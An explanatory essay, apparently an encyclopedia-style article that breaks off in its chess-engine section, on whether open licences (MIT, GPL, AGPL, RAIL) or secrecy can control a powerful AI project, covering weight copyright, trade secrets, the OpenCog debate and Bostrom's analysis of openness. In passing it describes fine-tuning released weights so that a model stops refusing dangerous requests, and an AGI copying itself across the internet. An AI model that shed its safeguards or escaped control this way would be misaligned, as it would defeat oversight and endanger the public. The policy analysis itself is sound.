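# Open-source licensing or secrecy as a way to control a powerful AI project

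## Licences, trade secrets and what each can control

An organisation that builds a powerful AI system can publish it under a licence, which gives the public permission to copy and use it on stated conditions, or keep it secret and perhaps sell access to it. The choice usually depends heavily on money, and also on credit and the wish for help from outside programmers. Some people who worry about dangerous AI have hoped that a suitable licence could stop hostile groups from building their own versions of a published system. Others have hoped that secrecy could keep a system away from anyone they did not trust with it. Both approaches depend on law as well as security measures, and the law on ordinary software fits trained AI models badly.

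### What a developer can publish

A developer who has just trained a language model (a system that produces text and computer code on request) could release several things, and each would let outsiders do something different.

The source code is the human-readable instructions for training and running the model. Someone with the code can study the design and, if they also have data and a great many computers, train a model of the same kind. To get the model itself, they need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The code of a large model is often unremarkable, as The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights* points out, and most of the investment is in the weights.

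Anyone with the weights and some code to run them can use the model on their own machines, where nobody sees what they do with it. They can also train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that no known technique reliably prevents such harmful changes once the weights are out, though researchers were looking for ways to make them more expensive.

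The training data is the text and other material from which the model learned. It can be used to train a similar model, and much of it comes from the public web. The methods are less tangible. They include knowing which designs and data mixtures worked and which expensive mistakes to avoid. A well-funded rival who learns the methods can build an equivalent system without copying any files, and employees take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

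Finally, the developer can keep all of this private and offer only access to the running model through an online service. The developer can then log the stranger's requests, refuse some of them and close her account. The developer has none of these powers over someone who holds the weights. The stranger can still save the model's answers and train another model on them, a practice engineers call distillation.

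An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence; a closed model's weights stay with the developer. "Open-weight" is a better term than "open source" for a model whose developer has published only the weights, though people often use the two interchangeably. The law firm Cooley warns companies against this confusion in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), because the weights often come with custom terms on commercial use and redistribution. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. None of the 40 that were not closed reached either of the two open-source tiers on a scale the G7 governments published that June.

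### One stranger, four acts

Now suppose the developer publishes both code and weights, and set aside for the moment whether copyright covers the weights. A stranger downloads the system and changes it, creating a fork, which is an independently developed version that starts from a copy of someone else's code or weights. She first runs the fork privately, later offers it to customers as an online service, and finally distributes copies.

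A project's licence determines what others may do with it. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, allows almost any use, including in closed products. A copyleft licence also allows forks, but requires distributed versions to carry the same terms and come with source code. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is one example, and the Affero GPL (AGPL) is a variant for software that runs on servers. A use-restricted licence forbids named uses or users. Examples include the Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) and the licence of Meta's Llama models.

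| Licence | Modify | Run privately | Offer as an online service | Distribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Yes | Yes; she may keep her changes secret | Yes, even as a closed product, if she keeps the original notice in the copies |
| GPL, version 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes; she may keep her changes secret | Yes, if the whole fork carries the GPL and recipients can get its source code |
| AGPL, version 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she offers users the source code of her modified version | Yes, on the same conditions as under the GPL |
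| RAIL (OpenRAIL-M) | Yes, except for a forbidden use | Yes, except for a forbidden use | Yes, if she binds her users to the same use restrictions | Yes, if she binds recipients to the same use restrictions; no duty to publish source code |

The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* lets anyone use, modify, sell and sublicense the software as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the permission notice. Someone else can therefore build a modified version into a closed product, and the original developer has no grounds to object.

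The conditions of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPL) start when someone gives another person a copy of the program, which the licence calls "conveying". A customer who merely uses the program over a network receives no copy, so a company could improve a GPL program and rent it out from its own servers for years without showing anyone the improvements. The foundation wrote a second licence to deal with this. Section 13 of its *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) requires anyone who modifies the program and lets others use it over a network to offer those users the source code of the modified version.

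Neither licence restricts private use. The AGPL lets a user make and run modified versions "without conditions" as long as she conveys them to nobody. She may even send the program to outside engineers or a hosting company, provided that they work on it or run it exclusively for her. The GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about the GNU Licenses* confirms that organisations have the same freedom. This matters much more for a dangerous AI system than for a word processor, because an intelligence service or a criminal gang that wants the capability for itself can modify and run the system privately without having to release its changes.

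Copyleft also works against confidentiality once copies do move. Suppose the developer gives a GPL-covered system to ten vetted laboratories. The licence gives each of them the right to pass it on, and the GNU Project's answer to whether one may distribute GPL software under a nondisclosure agreement is a flat no. (An engineer can agree to keep a client's changes private while she is developing them. That is about unreleased work.)

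The AGPL defines source code as the form of a work that people prefer for making modifications. That form is obvious for a program but less clear for a model. It might be the weights, which people do modify directly, or the training data and the code that produced the weights. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there are "strong arguments" for treating training data as the counterpart of source code. Most developers could not provide the training data even if they wanted to, because they do not own it.

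Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) come from AI researchers rather than from the free software movement. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenRAIL-M, from BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM. The licence forbids uses such as exploiting minors and spreading falsehoods to harm people. Anyone who passes the model on, or hosts it for others, must include the same restrictions in the next agreement. This is meant to keep the restrictions attached to the model, much as copyleft stays attached to a program, but people who improve the model may keep their improvements secret.

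### What the term "open source" already settles

Even a restrictive open-source licence cannot, by definition, prevent forks. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences as open source, sets out its criteria and the reasons for them in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). A licence that qualifies must let people modify the software and distribute their versions on the terms of the original. It may not exclude any person or group, or any field of use, such as business or genetic research. The rights pass automatically to everyone who receives a copy, a rule that the Initiative adopted to stop people closing software off with nondisclosure agreements.

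The ban on discrimination applies even where the law discriminates. Some countries restrict the export of certain software, and an open-source licence may remind users of those laws but may not include the restrictions as terms. The developer can still require, for example, that a fork take a different name or version number, or that changes be distributed as separate patches to the untouched original. These conditions protect the developer's reputation but do not let the developer choose who builds on the code or what they build.

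Open-source licences cannot exclude particular users, even plainly bad ones, partly because such clauses can outlast the reason for them. The University of California once licensed a program for designing electronics on terms that barred the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, people with derived versions of the program were still bound by the clause. The GNU Project rejects licences that require every modified version to go through the original author, partly for a similar practical reason, because the arrangement breaks down when the author loses interest or cannot keep up. An author worried about catastrophe might want changes to be slow and strictly vetted, but would then need a licence that is not open source.

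He cannot coherently attach an open-source licence and forbid harmful uses in a separate document. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2026. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of them, including 223 models under Apache 2.0. That licence grants broad rights, lists all the conditions on redistribution and does not depend on the user accepting anything. Chae and colleagues think this leaves no room for an added policy on acceptable use. Yet Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, has published such a policy while releasing most of them under Apache 2.0, so the licence permits things that the policy forbids.

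Rights under the AGPL are also irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its conditions. A developer can put the next version under stricter terms, which is why Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) advises companies to check each release. But people who already have the old version keep their rights in it.

### What makes a licence bind

A developer who gives up the open-source label and adds restrictions to the licence still needs a way to enforce them. Copyright and contract law can both do this, but they differ in whom they bind.

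Copyright forbids everyone to copy or adapt a protected work without permission. An open-source licence gives that permission to people who meet its conditions, so anyone who copies or adapts the work while breaking them infringes copyright, even if they never agreed to the licence. Under the AGPL, people can run a program without accepting the licence, but only the licence lets them modify or distribute it. They lose their rights automatically if they violate the terms, although first-time violators who fix the problem within 30 days of a notice regain them permanently. In 2008 an American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that terms of an open-source licence can be enforceable copyright conditions. The claim belongs to the copyright holder, so the GNU Project advises anyone else who spots a violation to report it to that person. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish went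 to court over the GPL, and the section on chess engines describes the dispute.

Only some clauses in a licence have this force. As Henderson and Lemley explain, American courts separate conditions, which limit the copyright permission, from covenants, which are promises that the owner can enforce only as a contract. A duty to supply source code with copies is closely tied to copying, which copyright governs. A ban on using the program to write propaganda is less closely tied to copying, and a court could well treat it as a covenant.

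The main weakness of contract as a means of control is that it binds only the people who agree to it, and a user may not have agreed to anything. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that the user had no real notice of. Henderson and Lemley observe that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, even when they should not. Somebody who downloads such a copy has made no agreement with the original developer. The developer could perhaps sue the person who uploaded it, but there is little point if that person is a student with no money.

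Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law in the United States can also override a state-law contract claim that would in effect create a private copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California applied the doctrine against X Corp., the owner of the social network X, which had sued a company for copying public posts that X did not own. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against building competing models to be the least likely to survive preemption. They think bans on harmful use have a better chance, because deception and malicious code raise concerns that have little to do with copying. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms.

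### Whether anyone owns the weights

Controlling a project through copyright requires a work that copyright protects. Source code written by people qualifies, but model weights probably do not, so a licence that relies on copyright may not control how the weights are used.

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process then sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody chose. Henderson and Lemley compare the engineers to a person who types a prompt into an image generator. The US Copyright Office likens prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist, and generally refuses to treat the prompt's writer as the picture's author. The engineers' influence on any particular weight is, if anything, more remote than the prompt writer's influence on the picture. Henderson and Lemley add that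 copyright does not protect procedures or methods of operation, and a file of weights looks very much like the working part of a machine.

Courts have long protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though nobody writes it by hand. But object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer did write, and there is no such text behind the weights. A claim to the weights as a compilation of the training data is also weak, because the developer rarely owns the data and scraping everything available is not a creative selection. The code that runs the model is likely to have copyright, but it is simple and interchangeable, and a stranger can load the weights with somebody else's code.

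I have found no reason in the wider legal commentary to think this an eccentric view.

Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, likewise says trained weights are unlikely to have copyright or to be patentable on their own. But no court has settled the point, as Chae and colleagues note, and the answer may vary by country. British law still protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, though the government proposed in March 2026 to end this, according to AIMultiple. Europe has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and Sousa e Silva's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) raises the possibility that weights could be owned under it.

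If Henderson and Lemley are right that copying model weights requires no copyright permission, some licences lose more force than others. Permissive licences lose little because they impose few conditions. Copyleft loses its means of enforcement, because someone who needs no permission to copy the weights cannot lose it by keeping a modified version closed. Use restrictions become promises that bind only those who agreed to them. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive model licence released in May 2026, grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so its users need not know which of those rights exist.

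### Takedown notices and trade secrets

Copyright owners rarely begin with a lawsuit. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), an owner who finds an unauthorised copy online can, without going to a judge, send the website's host a takedown notice that identifies the work and the copy. Hosts tend to comply because a host that removes the copy promptly avoids liability for what its user did. The user can send a counter-notice, and the host may then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued.

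Takedown notices are fast and cheap, but each removes only one copy. They cannot remove files already on private disks, and a network where users share files directly may have no host to notify. They also depend on copyright, which makes them much stronger against leaked code than against leaked weights. Meta sent takedown notices when copies of its first Llama model spread in 2023 but, by Henderson and Lemley's account, gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

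Trade-secret law suits model weights better than copyright does, because it doesn't require a human author. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because others do not generally know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. For a closed model, those steps would include access controls, encryption and confidentiality agreements with staff. The owner can sue anyone who obtained the secret by theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, or who received it knowing that it was obtained that way. A person who works out the secret independently, or by taking apart a lawfully bought product, does not break this law.

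An owner loses trade secret protection by publishing the secret, telling it to people who owe no duty of confidence, or guarding it carelessly. Publishing weights for anyone to download therefore ends any trade secret in them, whatever the licence. Distributing copyleft software has the same effect on its source code, which is why Cooley warns companies that want to keep their code secret about copyleft terms. The effect of a theft or an accidental leak is less certain. The thief remains liable, and so may a recipient who knows that the file reached her by mistake, but the owner loses protection against everyone else once the information is common knowledge. Whether a leak gets that far can depend on how quickly the owner reacts.

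Even a complete victory in court has limited value for controlling a powerful AI project. Damages can make up for lost sales and an injunction can restrain an identifiable company, but neither can take a dangerous capability back from an anonymous group that has copied the weights. Keeping the capability from such groups depends on security that stops them from copying the weights, because the law mostly deters people who have something to lose.

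### Three aims

"Control" can mean at least three things to a developer, and a tool that helps with one may defeat another. One aim is to prevent all forks, so that a single group decides how the system develops. No open-source licence can do this, and a stricter licence can do it only to the extent that copyright or contract law applies.

Another aim is to keep forks open, so that nobody can turn public work into a private advantage. The Free Software Foundation designed copyleft for this. Copyleft has a sound legal basis when people distribute code and a doubtful one when they distribute weights. It does not apply to a group that keeps its fork in-house.

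The remaining aim is to keep a capability from particular people, such as a hostile government, a criminal or a careless enthusiast. Open-source licences, on principle, exclude no one. Use-restricted licences prohibit certain uses, but these people have the least reason to obey the terms. Secrecy withholds the system itself, so its success depends on whether they can steal the system, find it after a leak, distil it from its answers or build their own.

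## The argument over building AGI in public: OpenCog and its critics

OpenCog is an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle as wide a range of intellectual work as a person can. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-founded it in 2008, and its developers worked on game characters, robots and conversation in ordinary language. It has not produced an AGI, so the argument over who should control one was hypothetical, but people raised most of the considerations that come up today when a company publishes a model's weights.

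The copyright notices in OpenCog's main code specify version 3 of the AGPL. That licence does not restrict private use, so it could not stop dangerous groups from using the code. Defenders of open AGI argued that openness would make AGI development safer even though such groups had access to it.

### The case for building in public

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made this case in *Open Source AI* (2008). He drew on his experience writing open-source software for displaying data in three dimensions.

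He begins with corruption. Elected officials and company directors take decisions on behalf of other people and sometimes serve themselves instead, and the usual remedy is to make what they do visible. In Hibbard's view the designers of a superhuman AI, and the people who pay for it, act on behalf of all humanity whether they like it or not. The temptation to abuse that position would be intense, so the public needs to see the design. (An open design would show how the machine works. It would not necessarily show what its owners ask of it in private.)

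Hibbard also wanted as many people as possible to look for errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that worried about superhuman AI, hoped to design an AI that could be mathematically proved friendly to humans. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that the AI would keep its good intentions. Hibbard sided with Legg, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. If no guarantee is possible, the next best thing is for many intelligent people to examine the design. If someone does find a proof, it may well contain mistakes, which mathematicians catch by publishing their work.

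Hibbard's last argument was political. He expected that societies would need new laws for superhuman machines and that the debate over them would be fierce. He argued that an open design would reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. He found the Singularity Institute's position puzzling because its long-time leader had expressed contempt for politics while insisting on strict constraints that only governments could enforce. Yet the Institute had made Goertzel its Director of Research in early 2007 and was sponsoring OpenCog. The two sides later diverged. By October 2010, Goertzel (2010) was rejecting the premises behind the view that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably end badly for humanity, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*.

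Hibbard recognized that malicious or incompetent people could use open code to build harmful AIs. He answered that competent and well-meaning people must build theirs first and use them to stop the others. He thought they would have plenty of time, because progress up to human level would be gradual and years or even decades might pass between human-level AI and any explosive progress. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details governments have arguably done well to keep secret. He argued that an elite has reasons not to use nuclear weapons, because doing so destroys wealth and costs it legitimacy, whereas an elite with a superhuman AI could use it selfishly every day and grow stronger.

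His evidence is slight, and he calls it anecdotal himself. He had been nervous about releasing his program Vis5D in 1989, but his fears never came true, and the people who gathered around it were generous and helpful. Few people have a motive to abuse a program that visualizes data, so a friendly mailing list is weak evidence of how strangers would treat an AGI.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, were more guarded. They worked on OpenCog and thought friendliness could not be guaranteed, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They preferred open development "intuitively" and said they would not try to argue rigorously for it. They distrusted self-appointed elites, even saintly ones, and believed outsiders find flaws in real code that they could never find in a theoretical description of it.

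They also admitted that terrorists or other malevolent groups could fork an open AGI project and make something terribly destructive. They took some comfort from how little use terrorist groups had made of the dangerous technical knowledge already public. They suggested that people who join such groups mostly can't turn published research into working machines, but acknowledged that nobody could measure this effect or say how long it would last. This reassurance also applies less well to AGI than to other technologies. Terrorists with a chemistry textbook still have to do the chemistry themselves, whereas they might only have to run a finished AGI and could then ask it for help with the engineering.

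Goertzel and Pitt argue that secrecy is not reliable protection either. Outsiders may subvert a closed group's leaders or use force against it, and a member may defect for money, for power or over a quarrel. They say that history is full of such cases, though they name none, and that nobody should take seriously a group's confidence in its own immunity. The warning seems right, but it doesn't establish how often closed groups fail, and secrecy can still be much better than no safeguard even if it sometimes fails.

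### The hastiest holder decides

Critics of open AGI, in online discussions around 2010, replied that people can run published code as well as inspect it. Suppose a project is nearly ready to switch on its AGI. If the code is private, one group decides whether the safeguards are good enough, but if it is public, every group that has it decides separately, perhaps after changing the system's goals. The hastiest group then launches while more careful groups are still testing, and the result affects everyone.

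This problem can arise even if every group means well. Philosophers call it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 groups each estimate how safe the system is, and all make honest errors in one direction or the other. The group that launches will tend to be one that overestimated the system's safety, because the others can't stop it. A single group of average judgement would make that mistake less often.

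The defenders reasonably replied that when a supplier of open software starts to abuse its users, they can take the code and start their own version, called a fork. In 2010, OpenOffice developers who distrusted its new owner, Oracle, did this and started LibreOffice. Sharing also makes it harder for a single disreputable organisation to get far ahead. The critics objected that a fork protects people from bad software on their own machines, but not from a harmful AGI that somebody else is running. The defenders answered that open code would at least give people a capable system to build defences with, whereas a secret system on a rival's server would leave them with nothing.

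I think the critics' reply was stronger here, because the defence works only under conditions that openness does not supply. It fails if one system leaps so far ahead that the others respond too late, if the competing AIs do not balance one another at every stage, or if a group can gain power by being careless about its system's goals. It also fails if someone adds secret improvements to the shared code, which open-source licences allow people to do in private.

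The critics' preferred arrangement, however, works only if secrecy lasts. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) treats a deliberate release and a breach as equivalent, since an AGI's guardrails would be effectively gone after either.

### A hundred holders and a thousand insiders

The two dangers are easier to compare with some invented numbers. Suppose that 100 groups hold the published code and each has a 1% chance of launching it recklessly within a year, whatever the others do. The probability that all of them hold back is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one launches recklessly.

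Now suppose that the developer keeps the code secret, but 1,000 insiders could leak it and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a year. The probability that the code stays secret for the year is 0.999^1000, which is also about 37%. The results match because, when the individual chances are small, the probability that nothing happens is close to e^(−np), where n is the number of people or groups and p is the chance for each, and np equals 1 in both examples. Halving the number of insiders therefore helps about as much as halving each one's chance of leaking, and is probably easier.

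A leak does not always lead to a reckless launch, so comparing secrecy with publishing requires combining the probabilities of both. Suppose the developer has the same 1% chance of a reckless launch as every other group, and any leak comes early in the year and gives the code to 99 other groups. The total risk for the year is then about 63% if the developer publishes, 40% if it keeps the code secret with 1,000 insiders, and 4% if it does so with 50. Secrecy is safer in both cases, but it has to hold every year. Fifty insiders would have about a 61% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, while a thousand would have less than a one in 20,000 chance.

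All of this assumes independence, meaning that knowing how one group or person behaves doesn't help predict how another will. But real groups read the same papers, use the same tests and watch each other. The next table keeps the 100 holders and changes that assumption.

| How the 100 holders behave | Chance of at least one reckless launch |
|---|---|
| Each has a separate 1% risk | 63% |
| Half of each holder's 1% risk comes from a mistake they all share | 40% |
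| All of the risk comes from a shared mistake | 1% |
| Rivalry raises each holder's separate risk to 3% | 95% |

The holders might share a mistake, such as trusting the same faulty safety test. In the extreme case, they are all safe together 99 times in 100, and all launch a dangerous system the other time. This makes the critics' 63% look too high, but it is an even bigger problem for Hibbard's hope that good AIs will restrain bad ones. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all would fail together would be one in 10^200, so there would practically always be sound systems left to help. If they all contain the same flaw, that chance is one in 100. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that AIs copied from one template may share a flaw, and that open development makes copying easier.

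Rivalry, however, can raise the risk per group as the number of groups grows, because a group that expects someone else to launch next month has less reason to finish its own tests. A launch can also be certain even when the average chance is 1% per group, if 99 groups would never launch and one certainly would. Publication makes the problem of a reckless group worse, since the people most eager to launch an AGI are presumably among the first to download one.

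The insiders are not independent either. They have the same employer, the same security rules and often the same grievances. Suppose nobody leaks in a normal year, but one year in ten brings a scandal that raises every insider's chance of leaking to 1%. The long-run average per insider is still 0.1% a year, but the leaks are concentrated in the bad years. The secret therefore has a 90% chance of surviving a given year, rather than the 37% it would have if insiders leaked independently, and about a 35% chance of surviving ten years. An organisation that wants to keep a secret should perhaps worry less about the occasional odd employee and more about events that anger many employees at once, such as the dismissal of a popular manager.

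Other features of real organisations make secrets less safe than the simple calculation implies. A spy will look for an insider with debts instead of choosing one at random. Staff also leave and take what they know with them, which is why Goertzel expected that big companies could not hide a slowly developing AGI for years (*Transparent AGI*, The Multiverse According to Ben, 2016). If a company has 1,000 posts with access to the secret and replaces a fifth of the staff in them each year, 2,000 people will have known it after five years. Dividing the work so that few people can reach all of it would reduce that number.

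The calculation also covers only betrayal, which is one of the dangers that Goertzel and Pitt describe. Having fewer insiders does not stop a government from seizing a laboratory, because the government needs no cooperation from the staff. It also does not stop a founder from misusing the system, because the founder already has access. The section on keeping closed models from thieves describes a real theft by an insider.

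### What openness does to the leader's lead

Bostrom's paper is the most careful treatment of the subject from this period, although he calls his conclusions tentative. He notes that a developer can be open about its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities, or goals and plans, and that each kind of openness comes in degrees. Even the most open laboratories of the time did not broadcast all their meetings. Bostrom uses "openness" without qualification to mean promptly releasing all the relevant code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

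He then asks how this affects the control problem, which is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

Openness probably speeds up AI research somewhat, but Bostrom thinks this matters less than how openness affects the race between developers. If everybody has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the front and the leader will have a smaller lead.

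A lead is useful because it gives the leader time for safety work. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI already works. If the nearest rival is nine months behind, the leader can do this work and still finish three months ahead. If publishing the code cuts the gap to two months, a leader who does the same work finishes four months after a rival who skips it. The nine- and two-month gaps are invented to illustrate Bostrom's comparison. The careful developer may lose the chance to influence what happens next, and a large enough pool of rivals will probably include at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards.

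Some safety measures reduce an AI's performance instead of delaying its development. If a safe AI runs 100 times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can accept the handicap until somebody finds a better method. Bostrom considers the loss of these two options, pausing and accepting a handicap, an important disadvantage of openness for the control problem.

The main argument for open code is that it makes a monopoly on AGI less likely. A developer with a long lead has time to be careful, but it might also keep the benefits of AGI for itself or use the system to rule everyone else. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) recounts that OpenAI's founders said that year they preferred many AIs to a few. The section on OpenAI covers what happened to that promise. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that users can truly own a model only if they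 have its weights, but that open weights also leave no gatekeeper to keep criminals out.

Bostrom thinks that preventing a monopoly would leave the political problem unsolved. A world with many independent AI powers may be unable to coordinate, which could be fatal if a future technology favours attack over defence. He gives the example of an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and ruinously expensive to guard against. The more groups that have it, the more likely one will eventually release it, by accident or on purpose.

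It is also unclear whether openness takes power away from small groups. A footnote in the paper gives a simple model. Suppose an AGI requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k with probability p^k. For a team of n researchers, these probabilities are q = 1 − e^(−nry) and q^k. The team is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to have all the ideas, and this ratio grows quickly with k.

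For a team of ten with ry at 0.1, p is about 0.095 and q about 0.63. The team is then about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the loner if one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely if three are missing. Secrecy favours big organisations because each group has to find all the missing ideas itself. When groups share what they have found, the winner may be whoever adds the last idea. Openness therefore gives a small unknown group a better chance of ending up in charge if the last obstacle is an idea, but if the obstacle is computing power, open code favours governments and companies that can afford the machines.

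Openness also has safety benefits. Bostrom thinks a team can fool itself about safety more easily than about capability, because poor performance shows up quickly and a safety problem may not. Outside critics should therefore help safety work more than capability work. Rivals also have less reason to rush if they trust that they will share in the benefits. But a developer that publishes now and reserves the right to stop later can't get the full effect of that trust, because its rivals can't be sure it will keep sharing once the technology becomes valuable.

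Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques, goals and the way a project is run, but worries about openness in code and science when advanced AI is near. Early openness does less harm, since most of what developers publish years before advanced AI arrives will have spread by then anyway. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want AI quickly, and openness may deliver it sooner. But if future generations count equally, the risk of extinction matters more, and Bostrom thinks the harm from a closer race then probably outweighs the benefit of speed.

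### Publishing the objective but not the optimiser

Goertzel and Pitt had asked whether there was a sensible middle way between a secret installation and a public project. Krakovna (2016) proposed one in *Clopen AI*, after reading a prepublication copy of Bostrom's paper. A developer would publish the code for the objective function but keep the optimiser's code secret. The objective function scores outcomes and so defines the system's goal, while the optimiser searches for ways to raise the score. With a chess program, the public could see that a win counts as one point and a draw as half, but would not get the code that searches for good moves.

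Publishing only the objective is appealing because the public has the most at stake in it and can understand it more easily than the rest of the system. Outsiders could check whether it represents society's values without receiving a working AGI. Krakovna thought releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might copy itself across the internet. She thought releasing none was impractical, since researchers want credit for their work and others need to reproduce it. Papers and data seemed safer to share than code. Rebuilding a working system from a paper alone is hard, partly because so much depends on settings found by trial and error.

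A published objective is useful only if the system runs on it. Krakovna concedes that outsiders can hardly verify how much of its technical information a company is sharing. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) gives the example of Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what the emissions software in its cars did because the law protected the code as a trade secret. Hibbard uses the example to argue for open source in general, but an AI company could likewise publish an admirable objective and run a different one, unless inspectors could also see its private code.

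The proposal also suits some designs better than others. In a chess program, a programmer writes down the goal. A language model is trained largely with a formula that rewards it for predicting text, then with further rewards for answers that people or other models prefer. Reading that formula gives only a rough idea of how the trained model will behave, because its behaviour depends on the weights. Publishing the weights to show people what the system does would also give them the system, which Krakovna wanted to avoid.

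A later essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, proposes a different division between what is public and what is secret. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making the hard decisions about them. Scientists could study the models and challenge the developer's case that they are safe. The weights would stay secret, out of terrorists' reach. This is closer to Bostrom's recommendation than to Krakovna's, and it is more practical for today's models because nobody has to separate a goal from the machinery that pursues it. The developer alone would still hold the system, so the worry about monopoly remains, eased only by outsiders' ability to see what is going on and complain.

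### One trick or a great many computers

The argument rests on a disagreement about what an AGI will turn out to be. In a March 2016 post on The Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel granted that if some fairly small and simple design gives dramatically better results to anyone who "knows the trick", there is a reasonable argument for keeping it secret, provided one trusts the people who hold it. But he expected AGI to be a large system assembled from many different components over years of work. A varied community could improve parts of such a system that no single company would pay to improve. Secrecy would also fail in practice, because the half-built system would leak as employees came and went.

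He therefore thought that critics made an unfair comparison when they asked whether the public or a trusted group should hold one finished AGI, because openness would change how the AGI turned out. He agreed that the trusted group might be safer if the system were already finished, but he expected a public project to produce a sturdier and more benevolent system than a company with a product to sell. He thought openness might make a nasty group more likely to get hold of an AGI, but make accidents less likely among well-meaning groups and groups with narrow commercial or military aims. He did not claim to have a conclusive argument for this. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will run the better system, since anyone who forks the code can remove whatever made it benevolent.

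Hibbard believed the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions could afford, so a stranger with the code and a few ordinary machines could not build one. An institution large enough to try would, he thought, have difficulty hiding the project, so governments could find and stop it. He also expected the winning system to already use its computers fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden explosion in ability. He speculated that making an artificial brain vastly bigger may be harder than simply adding neurons, because each neuron has more connections in larger mammal brains.

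Unlike OpenAI's founders, he didn't expect this to produce many AIs of roughly equal power. He expected the first few to earn money, spend it on becoming more intelligent and pull further ahead. He wanted openness so that the public could keep watch on those few.

The earlier arithmetic changes greatly depending on which view is right. If AGI is one trick that runs on ordinary computers, publication creates thousands of holders, so secrecy matters a great deal. But secrecy is also fragile, because any insider can remember the trick and take it elsewhere. If AGI needs enormous computing resources, perhaps five groups can use the published code. With the same 1% risk each, the chance of a reckless launch is about 5%, instead of the earlier 63%. Publishing the code is then much less dangerous, and hiding it achieves much less.

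However, computing costs may not be a lasting barrier. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* describes a pattern in which large organisations make most of the progress at the frontier and smaller teams soon reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. According to the paper, the large organisations are also poorly equipped to protect software from determined, well-funded thieves. Within a few years, the five groups could become 50, all with access to the public code.

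Hibbard's argument also concerns a system that each group must build and train for itself. Somebody who downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training and needs only enough hardware to run it. His barrier may therefore hold when a developer publishes only code, but fail once the developer publishes the weights or loses control of them.

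## Chess engines: a secret program rebuilt, an open one defended in court

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. People use engines mostly to analyse games, since the best ones have long been too strong for any human opponent. Nothing dangerous depends on them, but their programmers have tried both secrecy and open-source licensing, the two strategies people debated for OpenCog. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept its engine AlphaZero private but published the methods, and volunteers rebuilt it. The developers of another engine, Stockfish, published their code under the GPL and later sued a company for breaking the licence's terms.

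### What DeepMind gave away

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess from only the rules. Stockfish at that time used evaluation rules that people had written and tuned by hand, and it searched about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 a second, using a neural network to pick the promising ones.

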